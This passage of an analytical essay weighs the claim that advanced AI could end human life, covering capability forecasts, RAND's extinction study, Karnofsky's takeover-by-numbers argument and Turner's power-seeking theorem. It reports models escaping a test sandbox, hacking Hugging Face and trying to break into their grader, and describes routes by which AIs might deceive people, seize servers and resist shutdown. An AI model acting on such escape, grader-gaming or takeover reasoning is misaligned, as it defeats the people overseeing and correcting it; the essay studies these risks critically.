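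A more damaging criticism is that test tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their own companies. The extrapolation implied that the best models in September could complete tasks of 26.7 hours 80% of the time. Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's data was about 12 minutes, and his estimate from Google's was about 9 minutes, so the extrapolation was 133 and 177 times higher. When he matched the models more closely, it was 33 and 41 times higher.

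Naam's critics have suggested that some of the real tasks may have been impossible as set. This could matter a lot at his 80% threshold, because no system can reach 80% if more than one task in five is impossible. Even so, a 33-fold gap is hard to explain away entirely. METR's chart is good evidence that AI is improving quickly, but much weaker evidence about how much unsupervised work a company could hand over to it today.

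### AI's part in AI research

If AI can do the work of AI researchers, each generation of systems could help build the next one sooner. The best outside evidence comes from a review by METR, whose staff Anthropic allowed to examine internal data and interview employees for about eleven weeks in late summer and autumn 2026. METR concluded that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI was much of the reason, according to the Associated Press (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

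Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which is different from AI doing 80% of the research.

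Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

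OpenAI has been more open about its figures. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its staff still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. A second *Research acceleration* post, in November, described the agents' remaining weaknesses. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the part of the software that runs a trained model.

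### The forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts sharply within days of METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such AI would easily meet the definition of an advanced AI system.

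They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives the second half of 2027, and extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to scenarios that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. These methods are less independent than they look, because METR's report was the biggest single influence on the forecasters, who took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%. This mismatch is a reason both to take the news seriously and to doubt the model.

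Their dates have moved before. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo brought forward his date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the speed the original scenario predicted, and they later raised that figure to about 75%. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to fully automated coding, or whether any finite horizon would.

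Most other forecasters have instead expected too little progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that expert forecasters, AI researchers and the public had all underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. But corrections can also overshoot. In January, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, and by March she thought her forecasts had been much too low. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is very close to her original guess, although the tasks have changed since then.

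### Thorstad and the intelligence explosion

Many arguments for AI doom rely on an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster until it far exceeds human ability. The philosopher David Thorstad argues against this idea in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He considers it an extraordinary claim about growth that needs correspondingly strong evidence, and gives several reasons to expect the growth to slow.

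New ideas tend to get harder to find. Chip makers now need about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the same rate. Bottlenecks also limit the gains from faster work. If AI made half of a research project instantaneous but didn't speed up the other half, the project would go only twice as fast. Physical limits on chips and energy eventually constrain progress too. And in fields such as chess, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance. Defenders of the idea of an intelligence explosion, such as the philosopher David Chalmers, assume that a more intelligent system can produce a proportionately more intelligent successor. Thorstad sees no good reason to expect that to remain true for long.

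Suppose each doubling of AI ability multiplies total research effort by g, but the next doubling requires h times as much work. The next doubling then takes h/g times as long. If the first doubling takes a year and h/g is 0.8, ten doublings take about four and a half years. If h/g is 1.25, they take about 33 years. Thorstad's point about ideas implies that h is large, and his point about bottlenecks implies that g is small.

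The 2026 results weaken part of his case. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that progress has become about twice as fast, mostly because of additional AI labour, and that a shortage of computing power has not held it back. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. Some recent progress also came from new training methods that made further gains easier to find, whereas gains usually become harder to find. But Davidson still considers it plausible that a shortage of computing power will slow progress later, and he calls an intelligence explosion far from inevitable. He now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that progress will then keep accelerating.

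That seems about right, because a twofold speed-up over one year is poor evidence for growth by several orders of magnitude, and the physical limits Thorstad describes still apply. But Premise 1 does not require an intelligence explosion. Ordinary progress could also produce an advanced AI system, though people would have more time to react.

### Newport and the missing inventions

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, made a more basic objection in September 2026, after Anthropic employees publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligence. He writes that nobody knows how to build it or whether it is possible, and that if it is, many key inventions are still missing. In his view, making large language models (the text-trained systems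 behind today's chatbots) bigger won't be nearly enough. The companies reply that their models will work out the missing steps themselves. Newport considers this a way of avoiding the technical details and traces the idea back to the 1960s. He expects more hacking incidents from these companies, but not the end of the world.

Nobody has a design for superintelligence, but AI developers never had a design for today's abilities either. They trained networks and then found out what the networks could do. Not knowing how a future system would work is therefore weaker evidence that it can't be built than it would be in most engineering, where a bridge, for example, needs a design before anyone can build it.

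A reader commenting on Newport's essay wrote that early in the year the best models scored below 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult test of non-verbal reasoning, and that by September they had completely solved it. Another reader replied that such benchmarks are narrow exercises that do not measure raw intelligence. The result counts against the idea that present methods have stalled, but a system can master a test without having all the abilities the test was thought to indicate.

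Newport's dismissal of self-improvement has held up less well. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) recorded a similar objection, that simple mathematical objects trained on ever more data did not look like a recipe for self-improvement. Neither side had much to measure then. METR's estimate, which appeared two months after Newport wrote, is uncertain and partly secret, but it concerns an effect inside a real company and supports the view that AI can speed up AI research considerably. It is still unknown whether that speed will yield the inventions he thinks are missing.

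Newport's argument is also about superintelligence, which goes well beyond what premise 1 requires. Even if he is right, companies could still build a system that matches skilled people at most tasks useful for gaining influence.

### Checkable and open-ended work

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that people should think of AI as they think of electricity or the internet, and not as a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they and Bommasani now call advanced AI transformative and take the prospect of self-improvement seriously, which makes their doubts harder to dismiss as a failure to keep up with the technology. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, and they expect slow-moving people and organisations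 to limit AI's effects.

The gap has a technical reason. Developers have made much of their recent progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens the ones that succeed. This works best when a computer can immediately check whether an answer is right. Tests can quickly show whether a program works, but it might take years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, mainly of programming and mathematics, and warned that the acceleration might not extend to work that is harder to check.

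METR's November tests give this view some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the gap may be temporary. If AI needs good judgment to choose its own research directions, even a temporary gap would slow the feedback loop that the AI Futures Project expects.

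The gap matters especially here because gaining influence is mostly open-ended work. Negotiating with a government or running a long campaign against opponents who adapt has no correct answer to check against. A model could be superhuman at programming and still not meet the definition of an advanced AI system. However, some kinds of hacking are easy to check and may be dangerous enough without those other skills.

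### Measuring a bomb and measuring a model

The scientists who built the atomic bomb could predict much of what it would do. Splitting every atom in a kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about as much energy as 17,000 tons of TNT, so a bomb's yield depends mainly on how much of its material splits before it blows itself apart. They were less sure about that fraction, and their bets before the first test in July 1945 ranged from zero to 45,000 tons. The measured yield was about 20,000 tons. They trusted the simpler uranium bomb enough that the United States dropped it on Hiroshima without a full test.

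Later bomb designers sometimes made serious errors. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers misunderstood how one form of lithium would behave. But they had predicted a specific yield, so a single explosion was enough to correct their mistake.

Developers can predict fairly well how much a larger training run will improve a model's accuracy at predicting text, but they and outside testers find out exactly what the model can do only after it is trained. To assess how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It added a few tests of its own over ten working days. Benchmark scores can't be added up into a single measure comparable to a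 bomb's yield in tons of TNT. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability has no proper unit, because no existing measure ensures that one more point always means the same amount of improvement.

Tests can also show what a model can do more easily than they can rule out more dangerous abilities. The only conclusive test of whether a model could end human life would be the catastrophe itself, so any estimate has to rest on weaker systems and partial tests. As a result, proponents of the doomsday claim have no calculation like the one Szilard offered for the cobalt bomb, and developers cannot prove that a new model lacks this power.

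The evidence justifies considerable confidence that AI's abilities will keep rising and that several companies will be able to build whatever one of them can. An advanced AI system is a realistic prospect within a few years, though there is doubt about whether it could handle open-ended work. Confidence in a system powerful enough to end the world should be lower, because it would have to be a superintelligence, which nobody has built, unless much weaker systems are enough. If defenders of the doomsday claim assume a weaker system, premise 1 becomes easier to accept but premise 2 becomes harder to establish. They cannot support premise 1 with the high probability of a human-level system and then assume the powers of a superintelligence in premise 2.

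## Whether it would have the power to end human life

Premise 2 is that an advanced AI system would have the power to end human life or wellbeing, whether or not the system or its owner chose to use that power. A superintelligence is the most likely to have it. But if many human-level systems working together would also be powerful enough, the doomsday claim would not depend on a superintelligence, and would apply to something companies may build within a few years.

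### The RAND study

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025, is one of the few detailed studies of the question. Michael Vermeer, who wrote it with Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, also described the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The three set out to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They reasoned that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for an AI to wipe out.

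They assumed that an AI was trying to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed. Success meant killing every person, so the collapse of civilisation did not count. They considered three threats that people often call existential: nuclear war, disease and climate change.

Nine countries together have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The team concluded that if an AI launched them all, some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. The warheads could not hit everyone directly or irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would send up less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Ellsberg agrees that some people would survive. If every warhead killed 200,000 people, Smith's figure for Hiroshima, the explosions would kill 2.4 billion, or about 30% of humanity. Many modern warheads are far more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, but an attacker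 with thousands of them would soon run out of large cities to target.

The team took disease more seriously. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. An attack would have to kill 99.99994% of the world's 8 billion people to leave fewer than 5,000. Vermeer and his colleagues thought near-total lethality was probably achievable, but some communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to reach them too. The team could not rule out extinction by this route or decide whether it was likely.

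The RAND team thought ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries, and a few hundred million tons of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the team calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The team also wrote that it was unclear what an AI would contribute. Somebody would have to run a chemical industry nearly as large as the world's plastics industry without international monitors noticing.

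The team did not refute the sceptical hypothesis for nuclear weapons, could not confirm it for disease, and may have refuted it for heat-trapping gases. In Vermeer's summary, causing extinction would be very hard but not impossible, and none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

The RAND study is weaker evidence against premise 2 than it first appears, because it sets a higher bar than the doomsday claim. A disease that left 800,000 survivors would not meet RAND's standard, but it would easily qualify as a doomsday weapon, which only has to kill all *or nearly all* humans. The study also mostly examined the threats one at a time, though it acknowledged that an attacker might combine them and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

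The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that RAND gave no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods that people had already thought of. That is true, but the same objection applies to any list, so it cannot show that a fourth method exists. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, point out that even a superintelligence would have to work within the limits of computation and physics. Those limits still leave a great deal of room, since everything humans have built lies within them.

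### The four requirements

Vermeer and his colleagues identified four things an AI would need to kill everyone: the objective of doing so, control of the physical systems that would do the killing, the ability to persuade people and hide its actions, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. They concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail.

The objective may be the easiest to supply, because a person can type it. In 2023 an anonymous user told a program called ChaosGPT, which ran on a commercial language model, to destroy humanity. It did little more than search the web and post on Twitter. The next section discusses whether a capable system would adopt such an aim by itself. An AI also may not need this aim at all. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of an economy run by machines, most people starve although nobody is trying to kill them. RAND's finding that extinction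 requires intent applies only to its three scenarios, which don't include cases like this.

Software already controls some physical systems. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), another RAND paper, counts millions of self-driving vehicles, drones, and household and business robots. If many of them shared a flaw, an attacker could use it to take them over all at once. The paper's most detailed example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, which would put a million people at direct risk and disrupt a third of US container shipping. That would be a national disaster, but a million people is about one in 8,000 of the world's population. Robots that could do most human physical work would pose a much greater danger. In 2025 the market for humanoid robots was still small, and the software meant to control them still had many problems.

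AI already makes some lethal decisions. The Spectator's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026) recounts a New York Times report about a small Russian drone that attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July. Human operators sent it there, but an onboard chip chose the final target, and the explosion killed three civilians. The attack shows that armies will let software choose whom to kill, but the drone could not refuel itself, choose a campaign or build another drone.

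The best evidence on persuasion and concealment comes from an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. *How AI Could Kill Us All* (Klare, 2026) reports that two of the company's models escaped from a sealed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, using many agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) adds that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to break into the system grading them. Such teamwork would be very useful in a takeover. But the agents were eventually discovered, and RAND's gas scenario would require an AI to conceal an entire industry.

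Today's systems are furthest from being able to survive without people. Data centres need electricity, cooling and replacement parts from thousands of firms. Vermeer and his colleagues expected this infrastructure to shut down once enough people had died, which would leave the AI unable to kill the survivors. An AI that attacked before robots could supply and maintain its data centres would soon stop running. The gas scenario may be an exception, because the gases would keep heating the planet after the AI had stopped. The team did not include the AI's survival among the minimum requirements for that scenario.

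### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

RAND considered what weapons an AI might use. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs no cleverer than people could overpower humanity because there would be so many of them.

The argument relies on the fact that training a system takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system will take 10^30 basic arithmetic operations and that running one copy will take 10^14 operations per second. If the company spends as much computation on running copies as it spent on training, it gets:

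10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of running time

A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the total in years is:

10^16 ÷ (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 320 million

The company could therefore run about 320 million copies for a year. That is about 6% of the world's 5 billion working-age people, but because the copies would not sleep, at human speed they would work as many hours as 1.4 billion people working 2,000 hours a year. If the training had taken only three months, the same computers could run nearly 1.3 billion copies at once. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more cheaply, so that their population keeps growing.

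The result depends on the two assumptions. If training took a hundredth of the computation and running each copy took the same amount as before, the company would get about 3 million copies. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), also expects millions of copies, but he thinks each could work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at 100 times human speed would do the mental work of 100 million people, so Karnofsky's broad conclusion does not depend on his exact figures.

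It would be harder for the AIs to turn a large workforce into a victory. Karnofsky admits that people could shut down the few places where most of the servers are, so the AIs would need a headquarters, meaning property with computers that nobody could switch off. He suggests they might bribe, deceive or threaten people into renting it for them, or take over a company's servers while making it look as if they were still doing their jobs. From there they could earn money, develop weapons and build robots until they were strong enough to attack.

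Lack of money is probably not the main obstacle. UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025) describes how people connected an AI to Twitter and gave it some money to invest in cryptocurrency, and how the AI was later worth $50 million. It relied on people for that start, but plenty of others might do the same, and an AI with money can hire people who don't know whom they are working for.

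The physical world would slow the AIs down more. A hundred million extra engineers would not make concrete set faster, and they would all have to share the same robots and factories. Copies of one model also tend to have the same weaknesses, so a method that detected one might detect them all. Running a secret campaign against opponents who adapt is also not the kind of work at which AI has improved fastest. These points make the period before the AIs have a secure headquarters more dangerous for them than one would expect from their numbers alone, though they don't refute Karnofsky.

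A common objection is that many companies and governments will have their own AIs, which would help defend people. Karnofsky replies that this won't help if the AIs all cooperate against humans. That is a large assumption, but he makes it openly by asking what would happen if people consistently built AIs that worked together to overthrow them. If a substantial share of the AIs stayed loyal, people would have tireless workers on their side too, and he could no longer predict the winner by comparing the number of AIs with the number of humans.

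Karnofsky and the RAND team both assume a hostile AI, but Karnofsky is much more pessimistic. Much of the difference comes from what they count as defeat. Karnofsky means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, whereas RAND counted only killing everyone.

### Amodei and the internet

In January 2026 Amodei described future AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asked readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner. He thought such a country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to (Fortune, 2026).

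His warning in September was narrower. He feared that if AI kept advancing at its recent pace, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars and that later swarms could do more. He assumed the swarm would be more capable than OpenAI's but about as misaligned, so his forecast depends on developers failing to fix the misalignment in time.

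Security specialists quoted in Sabin (2026), *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, disagreed about how much harm such agents could do. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify thought taking over the whole internet was nearly impossible because it has so many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed out that an ordinary botnet costs its owner very little, whereas an AI swarm needs a model and a lot of computing power. A company that supplies the model can cut the swarm off, and attackers who run an open model have to pay for the computers. Lee called this "a clear leash". Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, however, said agents could cause many billions of dollars of damage by breaking into just a few widely used software suppliers.

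The constraint Lee describes would restrain a criminal gang better than an AI that could steal computing power or earn the money to rent it. Dhamani's point about variety is stronger, but some components are common to almost every network. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. An AI that could exploit a flaw in such widely used cryptography might reach many otherwise different systems at once.

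Even if Amodei is right, his botnet would be nothing like a doomsday weapon. The world produces more than $100 trillion of goods and services a year, so hundreds of billions of dollars is less than 1% of that, far short of what Bostrom counts as devastation. A long failure of the internet could kill many people by disrupting hospitals, electricity and food deliveries, but survivors would still have farms, tools and the knowledge to use them. Control of the internet would matter most as a step towards something else, such as the secure headquarters in Karnofsky's argument.

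### Ball and the missing steps

The science writer Philip Ball thinks that people who warn about AI tend to leave out what comes after the hacking. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he recalls that when CNN asked Jacob Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, Coxon pointed to the OpenAI incident. Ball thought the interviewer should have replied, "That's all you've got?" He also cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who noted that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. In Ball's view, the system was never out of control, because its operators could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention.

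Ball is right about Coxon's answer, which explains how an AI might gain access to something by breaking into a computer, but not how eight billion people would die. Greg Notch, a security executive whom Sabin interviewed, makes a similar complaint about Amodei's swarm, saying anyone can invent such plots if they don't have to explain how to get "from the concept to reality".

However, the objection does not apply to the whole field. RAND worked through the physical steps and found two routes that it could not dismiss. Karnofsky describes how AIs might obtain servers and weapons. According to *Book Review* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, spend a third of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on a specific disaster story, which they offer only as an example.

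A story in which AI ends human life in ten steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, has only a 35% chance of happening as described, and most steps in these stories are much less certain than that. Defenders can reply that an AI would need only one plan to work, and that it could change its plan when something went wrong. They often compare this to chess against a grandmaster, in which an amateur can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it. But in chess both players start with the same pieces. A grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a good club player, and an AI that starts without factories, soldiers or its own power supply has a handicap too. Defenders and critics disagree mainly about how large a handicap superior intelligence can overcome, and nobody has a way to measure that. A Lawfare review of the book lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in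 overthrowing humanity as one of three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open.

Ball's point about the off switch is good evidence about the OpenAI incident but less reassuring about future ones. Leading models already run in several data centres at once, and Vox reports that stopping a rogue AI that had copied itself widely might require shutting down large parts of the internet. Vermeer (2025) examines last resorts of this kind in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*: a global internet shutdown, an electromagnetic pulse set off high above the Earth, and a specialised AI that would fight the rogue one. He defines the threat as one to "human well-being or government continuity", a far lower threshold than human extinction.

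### Killing everyone and taking control

The Existential Risk Observatory's main reply to RAND is that conquerors rarely kill everyone. Instead, they show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. The Netherlands surrendered after the bombing killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of its population of 9 million. The same share of humanity today would be about a million people, so by this measure an attack far below the scale RAND considered could be enough to take over the world.

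The example makes conquest look easier than it was. The German army had invaded four days earlier with tanks and paratroopers, and the Dutch surrendered to an enemy that already had soldiers in their country and was threatening to bomb Utrecht. Their government escaped to London and carried on the war from there. An AI without an army could not occupy a city after bombing it, and it would need every major power, including those with nuclear weapons, to surrender. Still, the Observatory is right that taking control requires fewer deaths than extinction does. It may also require less violence, because an AI could hire people or use propaganda to persuade them not to resist.

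The change of goal affects all four of RAND's requirements:

| What the AI needs | To kill everyone | To take control |
|---|---|---|
| An objective | Extinction, or a goal that requires it | Any goal that power would help with |
| Physical systems | Enough to reach every isolated community | Enough to make resistance look hopeless |
| Persuasion and concealment | Until the killing is too far along to stop | Until shutting the AI down is too costly |
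| Survival without people | Needed before the last people die | Not needed while people do the maintenance |

The last row makes the greatest difference. Today's AI could not outlive the people who maintain it, which is a serious obstacle to extinction, but an AI seeking control would have strong reason to keep those people alive and working. Many human-level copies might be enough to take control if they could secure their own computers and enough human allies. They would have little chance of killing everyone until robots could replace human labour. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* finds a similar division among AI safety advocates, who widely agree that a superintelligence could dominate the world but disagree about whether people would die out as a result.

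Lowering the threshold makes the claim less precise. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks which outcomes count as being as bad as extinction. Disempowerment is not automatically one of them. Humans have almost complete power over pet dogs and battery hens, and the dogs often live well. People under the control of an AI might live in misery or in comfort, depending on its goals. They might also hand over control slowly, without any attack, as discussed in the section on permanence.

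But premise 2 concerns what an AI could do, and an AI with secure control over everyone could make their lives miserable whenever it chose, and could kill them later. The Observatory points out that once an AI was in charge it could take as long as it liked, and in that time it could build the robots it lacked at the start. Taking control could therefore be an alternative to extinction or lead to it, if the AI kept control long enough. People would have that whole period to try to divide it, deceive it or win back control, a chance they would not have with Kahn's machine.

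## Whether it would use that power

The builders of Kahn's Doomsday Machine would decide in advance that it should kill everyone under certain conditions. No AI company has made such a decision, so premise 3 needs an explanation of how a system trained for ordinary work might use its power against humanity. Misuse is simple to explain, because a person gives the order. The usual explanation for misalignment combines two claims that Nick Bostrom made in 2012: intelligence does not guarantee good goals, and most goals give a capable system reasons to gain power.

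### Intelligence and goals

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis. It challenges the common expectation that a sufficiently intelligent system would realise that killing everyone is wrong and therefore not do it. One example in the paper is a very intelligent machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

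Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, which is useful for any end, good or bad. He finds support in David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a system could know that murder is wrong and still have no motive to avoid it. But the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong, because a system might have desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might plan brilliantly but lack whatever faculty makes moral truths motivating.

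*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* complains that people defend the modest claim that a highly intelligent AI could in principle have hostile goals, then carry on as if they had shown that it probably would. This is true of some of the literature, though Bostrom himself noted that his orthogonality thesis concerns what is logically possible, not how easy it would be to build a system with a given goal. The thesis implies that we can't rely on intelligence alone to make AI safe, but it doesn't establish how likely a real system is to have bad goals.

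Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the standard case for AI risk relies on two different notions of intelligence. The claim that AI will escape human control requires general intelligence of the kind people have, which includes the ability to consider which goals are worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis requires only instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one already has. A human manager whose boss asked for as many paperclips as possible would eventually ask what they were for. A machine that could never ask this might also be too narrow to outwit people trying to switch it off. If the two premises use different notions of intelligence, the argument is invalid. If they use the same one, Müller and Cannon think at least one premise is false.

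The best reply is that a system's intelligence could be broad enough to outwit people without the system coming to share their values. A con artist can understand what a victim cares about without caring about it too. Thinking about its goals wouldn't necessarily improve them either, because the system would need some standard to judge them by, and it might have only the goals it started with. Müller and Cannon accept that an instrumentally intelligent AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. Their objection weakens any claim to have proved that superintelligence would be dangerous, but it doesn't show that a system good at planning would be safe.

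### Why many goals might lead to power

Bostrom's other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis from Section 1, is that some intermediate aims help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. The sand-counting machine has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't count sand while it is off. It also has a reason to stop anyone changing its goals, because a later version with a different goal would stop counting.

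Bostrom accepts that an agent might sometimes have reason to change its final goals. For example, an agent that was missing out on good deals because nobody trusted it could make promise-keeping one of its final goals and let others check that it had done so. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, goes further and argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals at all. An agent's reason to keep a goal comes from the goal itself, so once the agent drops the goal, it no longer has that reason. This matters because an AI that didn't mind people changing its goals would be much easier to correct.

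### Turner's theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put the idea into mathematical form. Their model contains an agent that moves between states, each of which gives it some reward, and always follows the path with the best total. They define the power an agent has in a state s as:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't control it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The average covers many possible reward functions, so power means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of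 1/2. A state from which the agent can move to either of two places and stay there has a power of 2/3, because the agent can pick the better one.

Suppose one choice leads to certain long-run outcomes, and another leads to a matching set plus some extra ones. According to the theorem, for most reward functions, an agent that cares about its long-run average reward will do at least as well by taking the choice with more outcomes. "Most" here means that if you take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions will favour the choice with more outcomes as will favour the other.

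In a small example, an agent can either shut down for good or walk through a door into a hall with three rooms, where it chooses one and stays. Its reward depends only on where it ends up. If the rewards for the four outcomes are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so avoiding shutdown is best three times in four.

Shuffling the values gives the same answer. Suppose shutdown is worth 10 and the three rooms are worth 1, 2 and 3, so the agent prefers to shut down. These four values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the 10 in only six of them. In the other 18, the agent prefers the door. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli proved that at least three-quarters of the shuffles favour avoiding shutdown in a toy world much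 like this one.

With k rooms, the chance that avoiding shutdown is best rises to k/(k + 1), or 99.9% for 999 rooms. Turner and colleagues give the example of the video game Pac-Man, in which dying rules out thousands of later positions. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's real scoring.

All of this concerns avoiding shutdown, and premise 3 requires much more. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They acknowledged that they had no formal understanding of when seeking power in their sense would disempower anyone else. An agent whose goal was to save whales would also seek power in this sense, because more options would let it save more whales.

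### Trained systems do not have random goals

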